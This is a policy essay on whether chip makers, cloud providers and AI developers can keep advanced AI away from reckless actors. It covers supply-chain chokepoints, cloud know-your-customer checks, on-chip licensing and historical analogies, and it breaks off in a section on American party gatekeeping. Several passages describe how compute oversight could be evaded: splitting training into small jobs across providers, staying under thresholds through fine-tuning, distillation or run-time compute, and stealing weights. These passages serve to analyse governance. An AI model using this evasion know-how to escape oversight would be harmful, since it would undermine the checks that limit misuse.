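# Whether a few AI developers and compute providers can keep control over who deploys advanced AI

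## Who controls access to advanced AI, and at what points

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, rent out the computers that run them and make the chips in those computers. Each can turn customers away, which makes it a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose refusal can stop someone else from obtaining or using something. The question is whether these gatekeepers can keep advanced AI from reckless actors for years, or whether their control will weaken. A reckless actor is anyone who would deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whether from malice, haste or carelessness. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, by offering it to others or by running it oneself. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training models to decline harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and banning some of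 them.

A small criminal group might want a highly capable model with no safeguards to help it break into hospital networks. It could open an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs its models on servers it controls and can block the group's requests or close the account. It could instead download a model that a developer has published, strip out the safeguards and run it on rented machines. The website hosting the file or the firm renting out the machines could refuse to serve the group, but the developer could no longer stop it. Or the group could train its own model, which would take thousands of specialised chips, and anyone who makes, sells or rents those chips could refuse to supply them.

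Downloadable models already have valuable capabilities. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, which includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

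### Along the supply chain

The chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that supplies EUV machines fit for volume production, according to TrendForce, a market research firm (2025). Chipmakers can partly make up for not having them by exposing the same layer several times on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but below the generation known as 7 nanometres, costs rise and more chips fail. ASML dominates the older machines too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts its share of immersion machines, the most advanced DUV class, at 98.7 percent. ASML deploys about 130 of these in a typical year, while a Chinese state-owned company plans five for 2026. A Chinese EUV prototype generates the light but has not yet printed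 anything with it. The Chinese government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic.

That makes lithography the clearest chokepoint in the chain, meaning a step that has few suppliers and is hard to bypass. ASML can refuse to sell machines or to service those it has already sold. Servicing matters because, according to Tom's Hardware, every advanced chip that China now makes is produced on installed ASML equipment. Governments direct many of these refusals through export controls, laws that require a licence to send goods, software or services to foreign parties. But ASML cannot refuse the criminal group, because it sells to a handful of chipmakers and has no dealings with whoever uses the chips years later.

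Those chipmakers include the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC took 75 percent of foundry revenue across all kinds of chips in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier, while Samsung took 6 percent and China's SMIC 5 percent. TSMC has rivals in the most advanced processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC. But those were processors for PCs and phones, and an AI chip designer that TSMC turned away would find no other foundry making AI chips in comparable numbers.

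Chip design is a little more open. Epoch AI tracks the flagship AI chips of six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share at more than 90 percent, but only of data-centre graphics processors, which excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. A designer can refuse to sell a chip, but after a sale the buyer holds it and decides who uses it.

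Most AI developers rent the chips and data centres they use to train and run models from companies called compute providers ("compute" means computing power). Ownership of AI chips is increasingly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to figures from Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together have just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

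In the rental market, by contrast, customers have more than three providers to choose from. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, for a total of 61 percent. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites figures from the same research firm for early 2024 that add up to 66 percent. Oracle and Alibaba have 4 percent each, SpaceX has 3, and CoreWeave, Anthropic and several others have 1 or 2. These numbers cover all cloud services, so they are a rough guide to AI.

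A compute provider can decline a customer, limit how many chips it rents to one, or cut the customer off. Sastry and colleagues stress that this power is physical, because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and can remove an intruder they notice. The provider is also the first in the chain who might refuse the criminal group because it is criminal. To do that, the provider must know who the customer is, which is the reason for know-your-customer checks, a supplier's duty to verify who its customers are and what they are doing.

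The next point of control is the companies that train the models. A frontier developer is one whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of these, SpaceXAI about 600,000, and the five together about 6 million, roughly a third of the world's stock. Much of the world's AI compute is therefore outside the leading laboratories. Other companies also have capable models. Chinese developers have built models such as GLM-5.3, although Chinese companies together own less compute than Anthropic uses.

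A developer's control over who uses its model depends on how it releases the model. Training produces weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. People can use a closed model only through the developer or its licensed partners, and the weights stay on servers they control. The developer can therefore decline a request, ban an account, or choose a staged release, in which selected users get access first and the public gets it later or never. Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify them, and the developer cannot reverse the decision.

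Cloud companies can act as gatekeepers to developers too, which matters if the reckless actor is a developer in a hurry. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's machines, many of which have chips that Google designed, so no outside cloud company controls its access to hardware. Corrigan makes the same point about competition, arguing that other firms have little leverage over a company that owns every layer from data centre to app store.

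Platforms stand between developers and the public. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face host models and the software for running them, while app stores distribute finished products. A platform can refuse to list a model or take it down, but it can't control copies that people have already made. Platforms also host a large volume of material. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub and reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023.

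Users are the last link in the chain, and some of them also control access. A business that pays for a closed model and builds a product on it can turn away customers. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can refuse to share it, but thousands of other people may have the same file.

### Training, running and copying

Training a model, running it and copying its weights require very different resources, so whether a refusal at any of these points has an effect depends on what the refused party is trying to do.

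Training a frontier model requires a large cluster of chips working together. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023. That implies tens of thousands of chips for one such run, and training compute has kept rising since. Clusters of this size are needed for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires general knowledge from a large amount of data. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a narrower purpose, takes far less compute, and Corrigan notes that anyone who starts from an open-weight model can go straight to it. The criminal group would do this, since Sastry and colleagues observe that changes after training that need little compute can also make a model less safe. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the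 outputs of a stronger one, is another shortcut.

Serving a model to many users takes a lot of compute, but running a single copy takes little. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion people. A single copy of a trillion-parameter model, about as large as the largest models whose developers still disclosed their size, takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold that, and thirteen chips would hardly stand out among a cloud company's orders. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

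Copying a model's weights takes almost no resources. That same terabyte fits on an ordinary external drive, and each copy can be copied again. But two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for controlling chips largely on this difference. They add that secrecy protects a closed model imperfectly, since hackers or insiders could steal its weights.

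Control over chips therefore greatly constrains training and large commercial services. It constrains a group running a single copy of a model much less, and it does not constrain copying the model file at all.

### Every gate or any supplier

An actor seeking to deploy advanced AI may need the consent of every company that controls access to it, or of only one. In the first case a single refusal is enough to block the actor, while in the second all the companies must refuse. The same companies with the same scruples therefore produce very different results in the two cases.

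Suppose five companies each turn the criminal group away nine times in ten, independently of one another. If the group needs all five to agree, it succeeds one time in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If it needs only one, it fails only when all five refuse, which happens about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so it succeeds about 41 percent of the time. With ten companies, it succeeds about 65 percent of the time, even though each still refuses nine times in ten.

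The assumption that the companies decide independently is doubtful. A law or a shared policy can make them all refuse, and a market slump can make them all relent. If the five always decided alike, the group would be blocked nine times in ten under either arrangement. Agreement among gatekeepers therefore makes a block more likely under the any-supplier arrangement and less likely under the every-gate one.

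Anyone who wants to use a particular closed model must meet the conditions of its developer and of any cloud company or app store that provides access. If the developer refuses, they cannot get the model unless its weights leak. Users can get an open-weight model from any host or anyone with a copy, then run it on their own machine or through any of twenty or more cloud companies. Corrigan describes an intermediate kind, the gated model, to which the public has limited access. If that access includes the weights, the model counts as closed only until someone passes them on.

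The criminal group, however, does not care whose model it uses. If four developers offer closed models that are equally good at finding flaws in hospital software, the group needs access to only one, so protection is only as strong as the most permissive developer's restrictions. Once an open-weight model reaches the same ability, the closed developers' refusals no longer keep that ability from the group. Epoch AI's various estimates put the time open-weight models take to catch up, called the open-weight lag, at three to seven months.

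Anyone building a new frontier model from nothing needs lithography, fabrication, chip design and data centres, but one willing supplier at each step is enough. The top of the chain has the fewest suppliers, but refusals there are also the slowest to take effect and the hardest to target. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines tomorrow, the chips already in data centres, equivalent to about 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, would keep working, whereas an AI developer can close a customer's account the same day.

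A gatekeeper can also gain or lose control without any company going out of business. Corrigan recounts that in January 2023 OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, which gave Microsoft the power to halt OpenAI's work. By 2026 OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave.

### What would count as durable

Control over access is durable if it meets three conditions. One is that it lasts for years, so a refusal that holds only until the next downloadable model appears does not count.

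Access controls also have to work against people who will lie, pay intermediaries and keep trying. A check that catches 99 percent of false applications will stop nearly everyone who applies once, but a group that applies 100 times under different names has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one account, if the attempts are independent.

Control over access also has to survive commercial and political pressure, including changes of government. Refusing sales costs money, though sometimes less than expected. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2026, yet the company raised its revenue forecast. Political decisions can also tighten or loosen controls quickly. The United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports to China paused, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to ship the more advanced H200 there.

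American political parties are not an encouraging precedent. Their leaders could once deny the nomination to a candidate they thought unfit, a power known as party gatekeeping, but they lost most of that power as primary voters took over the choice.

People disagree about whether AI companies will lose control in the same way. Some think control can hold because the supply of chips and computing is so concentrated. Others expect it to erode as party gatekeeping did. A third group accepts that refusal only buys time but considers that time useful. A fourth rejects the aim of keeping control, arguing that wide access to advanced AI is safer than control by a few.

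## The view that concentrated supply can hold

A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, but the machines that produce a frontier model fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a town and contain chips that very few companies can make. Supporters of compute controls therefore argue that whoever controls the machines can decide who gets to build such a model, and they expect that control to last as long as the machines stay scarce.

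### The case for controlling compute

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, give the fullest version of the argument. It has five premises: frontier models need a great deal of compute, compute can be detected, access to it can be denied, its quantity can be measured, and only a few firms supply it.

Compute's other properties matter mainly because developers need compute. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute that developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the increase came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because of scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how a model's performance improves with more compute, data and parameters.

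In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) extrapolates the growth in training compute. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, and a similar jump by 2030 would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could raise that much, so Belfield thinks governments would need to watch only five to ten companies.

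Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Even 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. They concede that a government could build one underground, and that satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing.

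Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their performance, so lawmakers can set numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties to assess risks and report incidents. Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard elsewhere. Lawmakers use these thresholds as a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which nobody can measure before the model exists.

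Sastry and colleagues argue that new suppliers cannot appear quickly, since EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Belfield adds that the key firms are in five allied places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and that buyers cannot end their dependence by stockpiling chips. Chips fall behind within a few years, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying from the same suppliers. If that is right, a supplier can still harm a developer by refusing to sell to it years after the first sale.

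Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but they rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. Their argument is therefore stronger for control over training than for control over the trained model.

### What cloud companies would do

Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are an obvious place to apply these ideas. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they act as intermediaries between developers and the government, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Cloud companies would secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules.

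Suppose a start-up with no safety record wants to rent 30,000 H100s for three months. The cloud company would first check who the start-up is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes checks of a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. The cloud company would then record how many chip-hours the start-up used, with warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. It would use technical data to work out whether the chips were training a model or serving one, and compare the result with what the start-up had told regulators. If the start-up lacked a legally required licence, the cloud company could restrict its chips or cut it off. Throughout, it would protect the machines against anyone trying to steal the weights.

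Most of this needs no new surveillance. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Training a model and serving it to users also leave different traces in power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how hard the chips work. Ansari reports that classifiers using these signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

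That figure is less impressive when the offence is rare. If 10 of 10,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, and the classifier was wrong equally often about both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 legitimate jobs. Investigators could cope with 500 false alarms if each job cost millions of dollars. More seriously, researchers measured the 95 percent on customers who were not trying to deceive anyone. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against disguised training runs.

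According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company cannot tell what kind of data a model trains on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. It could tell that the start-up was training something very large, but not whether it was a medical model or one for writing malicious software. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will help. This technique runs a job in a sealed part of the chip, which can certify facts about the job without revealing its contents. Ansari notes that current versions on AI chips work on one chip at a time, while a frontier run needs thousands working together.

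A customer can also split a large job into smaller ones. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and Ansari cites a calculation that its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. If they had spread the jobs over several cloud companies that don't share records, no single job would have looked unusual. The jobs would still have to exchange results, which once required very fast connections, but start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over the ordinary internet. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but they weaken the assumption that a large training run has to happen in one conspicuous place.

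Heim and colleagues aim the scheme at customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, partly to protect everyone else's privacy. It therefore would not cover the criminal group with thirteen rented chips. It also would not cover a company that uses its own data centres, unless the law treated that internal use like a sale, as Heim and colleagues recommend. Under that rule, Google's cloud business would be checking Google's AI laboratory, and a regulator would have to check both.

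### American rules for knowing the customer

No US rule yet requires cloud companies to do most of this. Presidential orders in 2021 and 2023 directed the Commerce Department to draft rules on identifying foreign customers, and the department proposed some in January 2024. According to the National Law Review, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department could also have barred certain foreign customers. The proposal did not cover American customers, but Heim and colleagues later argued for including those at frontier scale.

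The public consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis.

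In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, goes further and calls for a legal duty to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). A cloud company that screens alone risks losing business to one that does not, which is a good reason to want the duty to apply to every provider.

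The government adopted a narrower rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The cut-off is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Suppliers need no licence under this rule if the data centre will serve only US companies, even reckless ones. The rule therefore gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out where a customer's parent company is based, but no new reason to find out whether the customer is reckless.

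### Controls inside the chip

Cloud companies' records cover only their own hardware. A developer that owns its chips, or a buyer that has moved chips abroad, keeps no records for anyone else. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the hardware. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips, some in the chip and some around it, and graded how close each was to working.

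| Readiness | Examples from Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, classifying the jobs of cooperative customers, power monitoring, site inspections, refusing cloud access, export controls |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, software that verifies a chip's location, a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | On-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
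| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, built-in limits on linking chips together |

Location checks are the most promising of the near-term options. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. An exporter could use these checks to discover that a chip sold to Malaysia was somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

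A location check can alert a supplier to a violation but does not stop it. To let suppliers enforce their terms, researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to keep working. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip each hold an allowance that computation uses up, and the chip fails unless the licensing authority renews the allowance before it runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another design, a chip whose licence had expired would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. Either design would let a supplier cut off a customer after the sale, which it cannot do now.

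Nobody has built a working prototype that could withstand tampering by a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's assessment appeared, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already in data centres would never have them. Ansari also warns that the plan depends on a few manufacturers still dominating the market when the features are ready, because customers who don't want an off-switch will otherwise buy from a supplier that leaves it out.

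The security does not have to be perfect. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip with specialised equipment, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering expensive for companies and criminals, and detectable when states do it. The political objection looks harder to answer, because a country that imports chips would have to accept that a foreign authority could switch off its data centres.

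### From training to deployment

Even complete control over training would not give anyone control over deployment. Sastry and colleagues come close to saying this. They want governments to regulate development, before a dangerous model exists, because people can run, share and steal copies too easily for regulating deployment alone to work.

Restricting chip supply works against a reckless developer who cannot get enough chips to train a model, since an untrained model cannot leak. It does not prevent leaks from a responsible developer who is allowed to buy chips. Belfield reports that, as of September 2024, no AI company met the security standard at which it could probably stop cybercrime syndicates or disloyal employees. A developer may also publish its weights deliberately. In both cases, a criminal group can get the model even though the chip suppliers approved every step.

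Supporters can reply that chips could be supplied with conditions attached. Belfield proposes that governments decide whether developers may release high-risk models, and deny large amounts of compute to those that break the rules. A developer that released a model without permission would then risk losing the compute it needed to train the next one. Chip suppliers would gain indirect influence over deployment, as long as the developer planned to train another model and the government was willing to cut it off. The threat would do little to deter a developer whose own government wanted the model released.

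Compute directly restricts large deployments. Running 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once would take about 13,000 H100s, unless the copies share chips efficiently. A cloud company would notice an order of that size. Whether this protects anyone depends on how much computing the harmful task takes. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced cost about $1,000 per release, too little for any cloud company to notice.

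### Cheaper training and more compute at run time

Even if frontier models need enormous compute, matching last year's frontier models can take much less. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse indicator of the danger it was meant to identify. It covers more and more ordinary models as training runs grow, and it misses efficient new ones that are just as capable as the models lawmakers had in mind.

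Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose, and Ansari lists several methods. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. It can train a large model, never release it and distill it into a smaller one that falls below the line. Or it can spend more compute at run time, which doesn't count towards training, by letting the model reason for longer or generate many answers and choose the best. Regulators could respond by testing what models can do, but they would lose the main advantage of a threshold, which is that it applies before anyone has built the model.

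Growing use of compute at run time makes thresholds on training compute less effective, but it gives cloud companies more influence over how models are used. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons for days on thousands of chips, a criminal with a copy of the weights still needs those chips. This influence shrinks as running costs fall, and those costs have been falling quickly.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, answers the problem of falling costs differently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he argued that export controls on chips had not failed. Many people had concluded that they had after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 earlier that month. R1 was close in some respects to the best American models, at what looked like a fraction of the cost.

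Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that companies still spend as much or more, because a better model is so valuable. Greater efficiency therefore makes each chip worth more, so a rival loses more for each chip it cannot get. On this account, DeepSeek's model roughly fit the trend. It performed close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that other developers would soon match. The company reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought that a country could hide purchases of that size but not the $10 billion or $100 billion that millions of chips would cost. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

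Amodei's argument is persuasive about who leads a race, though his company competes with the developers that the controls hold back. But a reckless actor may need only a fixed level of ability, regardless of who is ahead. A better model elsewhere does not make a hospital's software harder to attack unless the hospital's defenders use that model. Amodei's own figure also implies that every fixed level soon becomes affordable. If costs fall fourfold each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years.

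The same figure gives a rough estimate of how long a shortage of chips should delay a developer. A developer with 1/*k* of the leader's resources reaches the leader's present level after log₄ *k* years, assuming that it learns of every improvement. That is one year for a developer with a quarter of the leader's resources and a little over three for one with a hundredth. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about twice as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned. A Chinese developer with a fifth of the Chinese total would have had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and should have been about 20 months behind.

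The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading models by only three to seven months. The calculation is crude because it compares whole companies rather than single training runs, but the lag is much shorter than predicted. Copying from American models and renting chips abroad could both help explain the difference. Either way, owning most of the chips has produced a shorter lead than the premise implies.

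### Uranium and encryption

Supporters of compute controls compare chips with uranium because both are hard to make, possible to count, and needed for a dangerous product. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and its members may export nuclear material only under the agency's safeguards. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using help meant for civilian purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still coordinates their refusals to export.

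Belfield wants a similar agreement for chips, under which only countries that regulated frontier AI properly could import large numbers of them. The supply of chips looks easier to control than the nuclear supply. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The nuclear system began weakly, so a slow start for compute controls would not prove that they could never work. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency's founding, and Soviet objections to inspectors held up other arms treaties for years.

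Critics prefer to compare AI with encryption. Sastry and colleagues themselves mention that the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that became a standard. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one such key in eight days using idle workstations. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, had already spread abroad within months of its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most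 of the restrictions in January 2000.

Nuclear controls lasted longer than encryption controls partly because a buyer who was refused had few alternatives. A factory for enriching uranium takes years to build and needs specialised parts, while a programmer anywhere could write encryption software from published mathematics. Encryption controls had worked better during the Cold War, when encryption mostly came in special machines. They later came under commercial pressure because banks, online shops and browser companies all needed strong encryption, and American firms were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer it. Nuclear exporters had far fewer customers, most of them governments, and the treaty offered those customers civilian technology in return for accepting inspections.

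AI chips are physical and scarce, like enrichment equipment, but they also have a huge commercial market, like encryption software, which creates pressure to loosen controls. The United States issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. After protests from industry and allies, it announced that May that it would not enforce the system. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a later draft with worldwide reach lasted only until March 2026. But the November rule tightened controls again, so chip controls have not collapsed under commercial pressure the way encryption controls did.

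Model weights are much more like encryption software. The January 2025 system controlled the export of some of them, but Morrison Foerster notes that the government formally removed that category in November 2026. The government's remaining controls are on the hardware.

The comparison with uranium fails on a point important to deployment, because every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, while a frontier model needs a large cluster only once, for training. A country that steals a bomb design must still obtain the material. After the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, Pakistan spent years acquiring parts and enriching uranium before it could make a weapon. Someone who steals or downloads a model's finished weights needs only enough chips to run it.

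## The view that control will erode as party gatekeeping did

Scarce hardware lets a company refuse customers. That power will matter for years only if the company keeps using it and the customers it refuses can't find another supplier. From the 1830s to 1968, American party leaders met similar conditions, and nobody could win a major party's presidential nomination without their support. In 2016, Donald Trump won the Republican nomination even though most of the party's leaders opposed him.

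Some people expect AI companies to lose control over who deploys advanced AI, as party leaders lost control over who ran for office. The political scientists who studied the decline of party leaders were not writing about AI, so what it implies for AI companies depends on its causes and whether they are also present in the AI industry.

### How party leaders screened candidates

An American party chooses its presidential candidate by a vote of delegates at a national convention. Before 1972, state and local party committees picked most of the delegates, who generally voted as their state's leaders told them to. *How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) describes this as a kind of peer review, because the mayors and members of Congress who influenced the choice had worked with the candidates for years and had seen how they behaved under pressure. Some states also held primaries, in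 which a party's voters stated their preference, but the results did not bind the delegates.

The Republican convention of 1920 shows how much freedom this gave the leaders. A candidate needed 493 delegates to win. At one stage General Leonard Wood, who had drawn the most enthusiasm in the primaries, had 287, and Senator Warren Harding had 65½. With the convention deadlocked, a few senators and party officials met overnight in a Chicago hotel suite and settled on Harding, who had won about 4 percent of the primary vote. The delegates nominated him the next day. Scandals marred his presidency, so the leaders' judgement was far from perfect. They mostly wanted a safe candidate who could win, and Levitsky and Ziblatt think this caution, more than principle, kept extremists out.

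Their clearest American example is the carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper claimed that Jewish bankers were conspiring against the country. In 1923 the magazine *Collier's* polled more than 250,000 readers about the next presidential election, and Ford beat every other contender, including President Harding. In the magazine's poll of 116 leaders of the two parties, Ford came a distant fifth. He never ran. The readers who responded were not a representative sample, so Ford may have been less popular than the poll suggested, but party leaders admitted that he had widespread support. They expected to stop him because they controlled the choice of delegates.

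George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, is a more complicated case. About 40 percent of Americans approved of him in 1968. He knew that Democratic leaders would never nominate him, so he ran for a minor party and won 13.5 percent of the vote. He ran again as a Democrat in 1972, after the party had changed its rules, and by May he led George McGovern, the eventual nominee, by more than a million primary votes. Then a gunman shot him, ending his campaign. Nobody knows whether party leaders could have kept him out again, as they had in 1968.

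### Cases from Europe between the wars

European party leaders didn't face primaries, but they had to decide whether to work with extremists who were winning votes. In Belgium, two far-right parties took almost 20 percent of the vote in 1936. The stronger threat was Rex, led by Léon Degrelle, who had broken away from the conservative Catholic Party. The Catholics could have formed a right-wing alliance with him, but their leaders instead expelled members with extremist views and joined their old rivals, the Socialists and Liberals, in supporting the Catholic prime minister, Paul van Zeeland. Degrelle stood against van Zeeland in a by-election in 1937 and lost.

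Finnish conservatives took longer to reject extremists. The Lapua Movement, which emerged in 1929, wanted to destroy communism by any means. Governing politicians found it useful at first, and in 1930 the prime minister, P. E. Svinhufvud, offered it two cabinet posts. Its supporters then abducted more than a thousand Social Democrats, and in 1932 it backed a failed coup. By then most of the centre-right had allied with the Social Democrats against it, and Svinhufvud, who had become president, eventually banned the movement.

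In Italy and Germany, established politicians made similar offers and could not take them back. The Italian prime minister Giovanni Giolitti gave Benito Mussolini's Fascists a place in his electoral alliance in 1921, hoping to benefit from their popularity. The alliance did badly, but the Fascists gained respectability, and the following year the king invited Mussolini to form a government. In January 1933, German conservatives arranged for Adolf Hitler to become chancellor, and one of them, Franz von Papen, predicted that they would have him cornered within two months.

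Mussolini's party held 35 of the 535 seats in parliament when he took office, less than 7 percent. The Belgian far right had won a much larger share of the vote, so popularity alone cannot explain why Mussolini came to power and Degrelle did not. Levitsky and Ziblatt attribute the difference to the choices of mainstream politicians. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four countries, which differed in many other ways. They are more cautious in a shorter version of the argument for The New Republic, where they call American parties one important protection against authoritarians, alongside the public's commitment to democracy.

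### How the leaders lost their veto

In 1968 the Vietnam War divided the Democrats. Vice President Hubert Humphrey, whom many voters associated with the war, entered no primaries, though stand-ins ran on his behalf in some states. Party leaders supported him, and he won the nomination on the first ballot. Outside the convention, television cameras filmed Chicago police beating anti-war protesters. Humphrey then lost the election to Richard Nixon.

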